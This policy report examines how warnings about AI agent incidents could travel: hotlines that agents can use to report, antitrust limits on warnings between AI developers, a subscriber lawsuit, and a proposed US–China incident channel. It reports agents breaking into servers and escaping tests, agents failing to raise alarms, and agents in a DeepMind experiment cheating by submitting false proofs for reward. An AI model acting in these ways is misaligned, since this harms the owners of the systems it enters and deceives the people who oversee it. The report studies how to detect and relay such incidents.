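Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research and one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, built the AI Contact Hotline. He designed it for agents with very limited internet access, which can often only fetch web pages, using a command called a GET request. To make a report, an agent writes its message into the address of the page it requests, and the hotline's server reads the message there. Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen* notes that the agents on the German wiki had used the same method to post their messages. An agent using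 the hotline can also hold a conversation, since each page it fetches can contain a reply.

The other service, the AI Agent Hotline at agenthotline.ai, is for agents with full internet access. An agent sends its report from the command line and can mark it as public. People can also file reports on both services. Human researchers receive the reports, according to Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien*, and would then have to find the developer or the victim themselves.

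Developers can copy instructions from the AI Agent Hotline's website into their agents. These tell an agent to report at once if it finds credible signs of unauthorised access, a security breach or the misuse of login details. Press reports of the launch name no developer that has adopted either service. Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* counted three reports from agents so far, two of them about an incident at Hugging Face. If those two concerned the July break-in, they came about two months late.

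It is doubtful that agents would use a hotline unprompted. Only five or six of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in considered raising the alarm, and none did. Google DeepMind got a different result when it gave 100 agents 71 hard maths problems and told them to follow the rules or risk losing their reward. One agent found a way to submit false solutions, and others copied it. By the end, 14 agents had cheated and 24 had objected. The objectors checked the false proofs, warned other agents and alerted the human organisers through a tool meant for software bugs.

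The DeepMind agents had an explicit rule and a way to reach the organisers, so the copied instructions might help. But agents can be wrong, and people can manipulate their reports, as Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* warns, so someone has to check each report before accusing a developer. A developer also has a reason to hesitate before connecting its agents, because a channel that lets warnings out of a closed test can also leak confidential data.

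### The US rules on agreements and information

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits independent companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which the plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can respond that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefits.

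Exchanging information is not illegal in itself. In a 1978 case about plasterboard makers, the Supreme Court held that such exchanges can make markets more competitive. The danger to competition is greatest when a few companies dominate a market and privately exchange current prices or future plans, because each can then adjust its behaviour to the others' without an explicit deal. An exchange can also be evidence of a secret agreement.

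Both the government and private parties can sue, and private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. For example, if an illegal joint delay cost each of 10 million subscribers $5, the companies would owe $150 million instead of $50 million.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law. Indicators include the technical signs of an intrusion, the flaw an intruder used and the harm done. Companies must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The Act doesn't protect price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges about future competitive planning.

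The exemption lapsed on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it that November and in early 2026 extended it to 30 September 2026. Messages sent while it was in force remain protected, but unless Congress has renewed it since, companies can't rely on it for a warning they send in December 2026. They could still cite a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

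Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department in advance, and the department replies in a public "business review letter" stating whether it currently intends to sue. In 2014 the department wrote such a letter to CyberPoint, a company that wanted to run a platform for exchanging cyber threat information, and raised no objection. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and the department can change its mind.

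The procedure normally takes months, which is too slow to help once an agent is loose. It would suit a standing hotline whose rules the companies had written in advance. The agencies can work faster. In the 2020 pandemic, they promised answers within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

### Three messages

Suppose one developer wants to send a competitor one of these messages.

| Message | Antitrust risk | Cyber exemption, if in force |
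|---|---|---|
| "Our agent is in your network" | Very low | Covers most of the useful content |
| "Our model has this dangerous capability" | Low to moderate, depending on the details | Covers flaws and attack methods, but probably not general test results |
| "We will delay our release if you do" | High | Doesn't apply |

Telling another company "our agent is in your network" doesn't restrict anyone's business. The recipient learns which machines to check and which passwords to cancel, and both companies go on competing as before. The antitrust risk is even lower if the recipient isn't a competitor. A developer's lawyers may worry about lawsuits over the break-in or about what the message admits, but antitrust law gives them little reason to withhold the warning.

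Telling a competitor that a model has a dangerous capability requires more care. If the developer adds that the model will go on sale in March at half the current price, it has disclosed its commercial plans. It could send the test that revealed the danger and a safeguard that works, and leave out the release date, price and customers. Safety staff could handle the message without passing it to sales or product teams. The competitor might then repeat the test and delay its own model. The delay would be lawful if the competitor decided on it alone, though a plaintiff could cite the message as evidence that it did not.

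A developer that tells a rival "We will delay our release if you do" is offering to limit competition. In 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, telephoned the president of Braniff, a rival airline, and told him to raise fares by 20%. "I'll raise mine the next morning," he said. Braniff's president recorded the call and refused. A federal appeals court ruled that the offer alone could be an attempt to monopolise the market. Price-fixing is a clearer offence than agreeing to delay a product for safety, but the FTC can also pursue an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition, even if the rival doesn't accept it.

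A good motive would not necessarily make the agreement legal. A professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because companies can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to delay releases because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. A narrow safety standard that let each company choose its own release date would be easier to defend.

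EU law leads to similar answers. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and looser coordination that restrict competition, and a single meeting between competitors can be enough to break it. Companies can defend an agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, encourages organisations to exchange warnings but does not exempt them from competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. The companies were allowed to cooperate on the technology, but not to agree on how far each would improve it.

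### The lawsuit and the request for a waiver

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other paying subscribers throughout the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their main claim: the four companies agreed to slow AI development, which makes the subscriptions less valuable. (SpaceXAI is the name that xAI now uses.)

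The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei. They also cite a July statement by senior employees, and their description of it matches "Pacing the Frontier". They accept that each company may slow down on its own. According to ETV Bharat, they also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. US law protects such requests.

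The four companies did not immediately comment, and no court appears to have ruled on the claims by December 2026. To survive a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs must present facts that make an agreement plausible. Four executives expressing similar views on one day is weak evidence of an agreement, especially since Altman's clearest promise was about evaluators. Evidence of a private arrangement on release dates would be much stronger. Plaintiffs might point to OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, but a company may lawfully delay a release on its own.

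Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, writing that it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs or "at least" enabled them. Officials would not have to take part, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman disagreed about the timing. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin.

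A promise by the Justice Department not to sue would leave the companies open to lawsuits like this one, so a full waiver needs a basis in legislation, which the Accord does not provide. In 1940 the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that had fixed prices with the knowledge of government officials, because no statute had authorised the arrangement. Companies can meet under the Accord to write safety standards, but Trump's signature doesn't protect an agreement about when to release models.

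An existing law, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, might allow developers to coordinate. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the government could argue that the law covers agreements about agents that break into computer systems. Officials would have to supervise the agreement, whereas Amodei's waiver would let the companies talk without them.

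### Does the law prevent useful warnings?

People who want a waiver argue that legal risk can keep a company from talking even if it would win in court. A safety researcher doesn't know which conversation a plaintiff will quote, so cautious lawyers may forbid them all. Forum members reportedly limited what they shared about distillation for this reason. The agencies made the rules harder to predict in December 2024, when they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The subscribers' lawsuit followed public statements, which companies might expect to be safer than private calls.

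The case for strict rules starts with the companies' commercial interests. Developers spend heavily to keep up with one another, so a joint slowdown would save them money even if it did nothing for safety. Writing standards that only large companies could afford to meet could also protect them from smaller rivals. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

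His worry has an American precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest US carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint programme on air pollution to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies had presented the programme as cooperation in the public interest. They settled without admitting guilt and promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls.

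Both arguments are strongest for talks about pace. The claim that antitrust law prevents contact is weak for warnings about break-ins. OpenAI reported a software flaw to JFrog within a day, and it needed no waiver to tell Hugging Face whose agents had been on Hugging Face's servers. Warnings about capabilities fall between these two cases, and a business review letter could settle much of the doubt about them. To get one, the companies would have to submit a written procedure that states who may talk to whom and which commercial details they must leave out. Because the department publishes its letters, subscribers and smaller rivals could also read the rules.

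## The United States–China channel for AI incidents, 2024 to 2026

US antitrust law would not stop an American developer from telling a Chinese company that an AI agent had entered the Chinese company's servers. But the Chinese government would also want to know whether the US government was behind the intrusion, and it might not accept a company's answer. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not said publicly who will answer it.

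### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023, they agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of AI. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a "red phone" for AI emergencies. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but accomplished little. Four people who attended said that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions on China's access to AI technology.

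About three weeks later, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a hotline for incidents involving civilian or military AI. The governments could build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. Ruhl, who managed a fund that had paid for CNAS's work on autonomous incidents, modeled the proposal on the 1963 hotline and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. Because the 1971 agreement required notice of some missile launches, he suggested that an AI agreement might require notice of major training runs and new military systems that use AI.

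Ruhl gave two examples of calls that might be made on the line. In one, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and US officers tell the Chinese military that nobody ordered the drone's actions. In the other, China learns that an AI system in a third country is buying up assets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and it has minutes to consult Washington. Ruhl also cited a Chinese supporter of such measures, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, who had pointed to the 1972 naval agreement as a model for managing the rivalry.

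In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not create a hotline for AI incidents.

By the spring of 2026, both governments had more reason to want a channel. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, link the American change to Mythos, a model that Anthropic released only to a limited group. The Trump administration then issued an executive order strengthening its oversight of frontier models. Elmgren and Koh add that Mythos also worried Chinese specialists.

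Meanwhile, China had begun to plan for AI emergencies at home. Xi has repeatedly called for systems to monitor technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and has singled out 技术失控, "technological loss of control". The National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. This gives agencies a reason to prepare, but companies still need to know which events to report and to whom. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Shanghai AI Lab also developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that the results resembled his company's. If so, the two sides at least had similar evidence to discuss, which they had lacked in Geneva.

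Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two countries would establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists, and expected talks on it within four to eight weeks. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that he also told CNBC he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official could reasonably have seen this as an attempt to write the rules alone.

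### The September agreement and its two names

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, four days before the next summit. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal. His usual counterpart in these talks is Chinese vice premier He Lifeng.

On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China's position was the same (reproduced in Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The White House announced the channel the next day, 25 September. The announcement is compatible with Trump's message, because the channel is an alert system and doesn't restrict what either country builds.

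The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), whose researchers had earlier studied crisis communication between states, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Instead, the American government issued a fact sheet and the Chinese government made a set of statements, each using its own terminology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) gives the Chinese name for the talks, and Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports a Chinese spokesperson's comment on the terms.

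| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Chinese media confirmed a channel for AI incidents |
| The term | Both countries agreed to use "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording, and itself writes "AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | – |

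Trump and the White House Accord use "superintelligence" (SI) for the same systems as "artificial intelligence". Trump dropped "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. Most researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for an AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. If an ordinary test agent broke into a hospital, an official who wanted to avoid a call could point out that, by the researchers' definition, this was not an SI incident. The Chinese word for AI leaves less room for that excuse.

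A sentence in the channel's rules stating that both terms mean any AI system would remove the problem. The word "incident" is harder to settle. Neither government has published a definition, and even if the two agreed on what AI is, they could disagree about whether a stolen password warrants a call.

### November in Shenzhen

Bessent described the plan in more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, and he repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China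 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) suggests that they agreed on limits, but the article's only basis is an NBC interview in which Trump said he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimal guardrails. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed the definition. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, relying on Reuters, reports the same exchange. In Washington on 20 November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few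 results* (2026). The two leaders may well have agreed that some limits are desirable, but no one has shown that they agreed on any particular limit.

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency attributed a more general statement to Xi. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him calling on both countries to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that Washington had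 not yet published its own summary.

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. The Korea Times had interpreted the promise as referring to the leaders' own meeting. If so, their hour-long meeting, which also covered trade, Iran and farm goods, may have fulfilled it. Reports from the days after the summit do not mention a separate session of officials or a test of the channel. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

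On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. Bessent's department was therefore tightening chip controls while he negotiated the channel. Beijing still promised more cooperation on AI that week, which is some evidence that the arrangement can withstand strain. But Beijing had other reasons to keep the summit friendly, so this doesn't prove that the channel would survive a worse dispute.

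### A design from IAPS

After the Beijing summit, while the governments were still discussing a dialogue, Elmgren and Koh published provisional recommendations for a channel. They found four weaknesses in the existing lines of communication: they are slow, they have no procedures for AI, political quarrels interrupt them, and the people on them lack technical knowledge.

Elmgren and Koh propose a channel with two members, the United States and China, because these countries lead in AI and a small group is easier to organise. Others could be admitted later, but until then the channel would leave out most of the possible victims. If it had existed in this form when the Australian health portal was broken into, Australia would not have been a member.

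Participation would be voluntary, and messages would carry facts without committing anyone to act. Officials would exchange technical information about an incident but not intelligence, and they would not use the channel to argue about who was to blame or how to govern AI. The channel would cover risks that threaten both countries, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by a third party and misuse by criminals. If one government plainly attacked the other with AI, the two governments would use other means.

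Elmgren and Koh want the two sides to exchange messages regularly even when there is no crisis, as the US and Soviet operators did by sending each other passages of literature. They also want the channel to be formally recognized, with provisions for renewal, so that it still has a budget and staff after the officials who created it leave.

Civilian agencies are the preferred hosts in one proposal because governments tend to cut military contacts first in a dispute. In its example, the US State Department would lead and CAISI would supply the technical knowledge. The State Department has run the US end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for decades, and CAISI already deals with the large developers. The director could come from one and the deputy from the other. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees security assessments of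 models before release and is close to the country's leaders. The Cyberspace Administration could lead instead, which would put technical staff closer to the channel.

The governments' negotiators, Bessent and He Lifeng, are economic officials. Their involvement has helped in getting an agreement because both have their leaders' confidence. If they also run the channel, the same people will handle tariffs and break-ins, and each side may be tempted to withhold cooperation on one to gain something on the other.

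A three-tier framework would determine when and how officials use the channel. Elmgren and Koh draw on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. If the tiers follow this distinction, the first would cover routine exchanges, the second would cover notice that an incident has happened, and the third would cover contact while both sides are still containing it. Elmgren and Koh write "notification" instead of "reporting" because nobody would be legally required to send anything.

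Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a larger institution around such notices, modeled on the US–China consultations on military safety at sea, which date from 1998. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information about risks, set up the notification procedure and review incidents afterwards. Subgroups would include people from industry, so developers would have some part in writing the procedures. The maritime consultations are a mixed precedent because China has broken them off during political disputes and later returned to them.

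Kelly and colleagues at IST likewise emphasize regular contact, writing in the title of their commentary that "Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* recommends starting with a working group that shares information that is easy to share and takes on harder subjects later.

### What would count

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or tampered with, and endangers life or property so badly that it "requires an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse.

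Others would set the threshold lower. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected both sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy memo, proposes that governments report within 48 hours any incident that causes death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour.

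The differences matter most for small incidents. In the table, an American agent causes each event in China by accident.

| Definition | Copies files from a company, harming nobody | Shuts down one hospital for two hours | Disrupts power in several provinces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh | Probably not | Uncertain | Yes |
| Triolo's trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chan's expectation | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
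| The memo with numbers | Only if losses pass $200,000 | Yes | Yes |

Most of the agent break-ins of 2026 resemble the first column. If Hugging Face had been Chinese, the break-in there would probably not have been reported through the channel under Elmgren and Koh's definition, even though a government might mistake such an event for espionage. Triolo's trigger would cover it, but it would also cover every case of an agent guessing a password, and officials who receive many trivial notices may stop reading them. The tiers could resolve this if small break-ins went into the routine exchange and only dangerous ones triggered an alert.

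Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly if either kind of incident affects the systems that control nuclear weapons, or something similarly critical. Her second category includes attacks by governments, while Elmgren and Koh's channel would cover attacks by criminals but not by governments. The recipient of a first alert often can't tell whether a government is behind the incident, so a rule that excludes hostile acts by the other government works only if officials may use the line to ask whether it was responsible.

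Some specialists expect less from the arrangement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September result may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET would be content if the two sides began discussing how each sees the risks. Zhu Feng, a professor at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, but told NDTV that it would not change the American decision to compete strategically with China.

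### A Friday night in San Francisco

Suppose that at 21:00 on a Friday in December (13:00 on Saturday in Hangzhou), a monitoring tool at an American developer reports that a test agent has escaped. The agent is in the systems of a Hangzhou company that stores hospital records. It has copied files but harmed nobody. The table shows how the warning would travel from the developer to the Hangzhou company.

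| Step | Rule | Office | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alerts the developer's staff | The company's own | The company's security team | Set by the company; 30 minutes at OpenAI |
| The developer tells the US government | **None for this break-in** | CAISI, if the developer chooses to call | **None** |
| Washington decides whether to warn Beijing | **No published threshold** | **Not named** | **None** |
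| Washington sends the notice | **No published form or language** | **Not named** | **None** |
| Beijing confirms receipt and assesses it | **None published** | **Not named** | **None** |
| Beijing warns the Hangzhou company | **None published for foreign notices** | Possibly the Cyberspace Administration | **None** |
| The company checks its servers and answers | **None published** | **No return route named** | **None** |

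The second row shows the most serious gap. California's law would not apply because nobody was hurt, and no federal law would require the developer to call the government. It is midnight in Washington, and the developer's known contacts at CAISI are the people who test its models. If the developer's lawyers prefer to wait until Monday, the US government will have nothing to send through the channel, however good it is.

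The company in Hangzhou has a stricter duty. Under China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious incident within one hour, and most other companies within four. If the company notices the agent at 14:00 and the breach is serious enough, it must tell Chinese officials by 18:00, five hours after the developer's alert. Those officials might trace the traffic to an American company and call Washington. An American official could then truthfully say that the government knows of no such operation, but the denial could sound like a lie.

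Triolo thinks both governments first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and only then a threshold for notifying each other. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel now because it will take time and the risks are growing quickly. Starting now seems better for passing on warnings, since a developer could volunteer one at any time and someone has to be ready to relay it. Triolo's point holds when no warning comes, because as long as American companies are allowed to keep break-ins to themselves, Beijing can infer almost nothing from the silence.

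The last steps are easier to arrange. The Chinese regulator already supervises AI companies, and Z.ai says it has government contacts for emergencies. But the company in Hangzhou may not make AI, so the regulator would also need contacts at hospitals, banks and cloud providers. The developer could also write to the company directly, which would probably secure the files fastest. However, a message from an unknown American claiming to own the intruder would look much like fraud until the Chinese government could confirm it.

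If a Chinese developer's agent entered an American hospital's systems, Beijing would have to warn Washington. China's rules for AI developers mainly concern content, so its government might also depend on the company to report the incident voluntarily. Because it supervises its companies closely, it could learn of the accident sooner than Washington would learn of one caused by an American developer's agent. Passing the news on would be a political decision.

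### If China doesn't answer

China has left American calls unanswered before, and in 2024 Ruhl saw this as the main difficulty. He also considered it a reason to work harder on hotlines, because the two countries never developed the habit of crisis communication that the United States and the Soviet Union developed as a result of the Cuban missile crisis.

A technical notice depends less on a reply than a call between leaders does. If a duty officer is allowed to accept a technical message even without permission to discuss it, the Hangzhou company can get its warning while the leaders are still deciding what to say. Elmgren and Koh also chose civilian hosts, which partly separates the channel from the military contacts that China has suspended most often. They concede that no US–China channel is immune to political shocks.

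The channel's strongest safeguard is that both sides should fear the same accidents, since a government that expects to need warnings has less reason to withhold its own cooperation to win concessions elsewhere. This is plausible now that Chinese planners treat AI incidents as emergencies, but it remains untested. It also works better for American accidents than for Chinese ones, because Washington can notify a Chinese office that never replies but can't make that office report accidents in China.

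### What a notice gives away

Trump expressed the American worry bluntly after the September summit, saying that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, supports channels for managing a crisis but warns against letting them lead to enforceable limits. Its *AI Dialogue with China* points out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke for years, both began with talks.

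A voluntary notice imposes no limit, so R Street's warning applies to what might come later. The more immediate danger is that the notice's details can reveal the agent's skill or an unpatched software flaw. Since 2021, Chinese law has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials fear that Chinese intelligence agencies use such reports to attack others.

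The proposals differ widely in what they would reveal. Ruhl suggests giving notice before major training runs. A rival could learn from this how the race stands, which can make a close competitor less careful in the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu. The notice proposed in the memo with the $200,000 threshold would include a model card. Elmgren and Koh would limit the notice to technical facts about the incident. In the Hangzhou case, the developer could first send only what the company needs to find and block the agent. It could withhold details of the flaw until the software's maker had a fix ready, unless the company needed them sooner.

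Some information will still leak. A Chinese analyst could infer from the logs in Hangzhou that the agent was skilled, but would have those logs even if Washington hadn't called. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. American developers will also want to know who in their own government can read what they send.

### Whether Beijing would believe it

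Chinese officials might suspect that the "accident" was cover for an intelligence operation. Matching logs would establish whose agent it was, as the stolen credentials did for OpenAI and Hugging Face, but they would not rule out that someone in Washington had asked for the records.

Elmgren and Koh's rule against attribution makes this harder. The rule is sensibly meant to keep accusations out of the channel, but it would also exclude the most useful sentence in the notice, "the agent belongs to one of our companies," because that is an attribution too. The rule should therefore bar a government from accusing the other but let it identify its own side's agent. Officials who receive a notice would need permission to ask whether the activity has stopped and where the copied files are.

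A prompt notice is somewhat more credible. If it arrives before the Hangzhou company has found the agent, the sender has given up the chance to stay undetected, which a spy would seldom do. A notice that arrives only after China's investigators have traced the traffic is much weaker evidence of an accident, because by then a caught spy would also want to call it one.

Chinese officials could learn more from the post-incident review that Godek and Elmgren propose if the developer let Chinese specialists see the test instructions and the agent's record. The review would come weeks later, and American officials might refuse to open such records to a rival. Over several incidents, though, Chinese officials could check whether earlier notices had been accurate and whether the copied data had turned up anywhere. The first incident notice will have no track record behind it unless the two offices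 have already exchanged routine notices.
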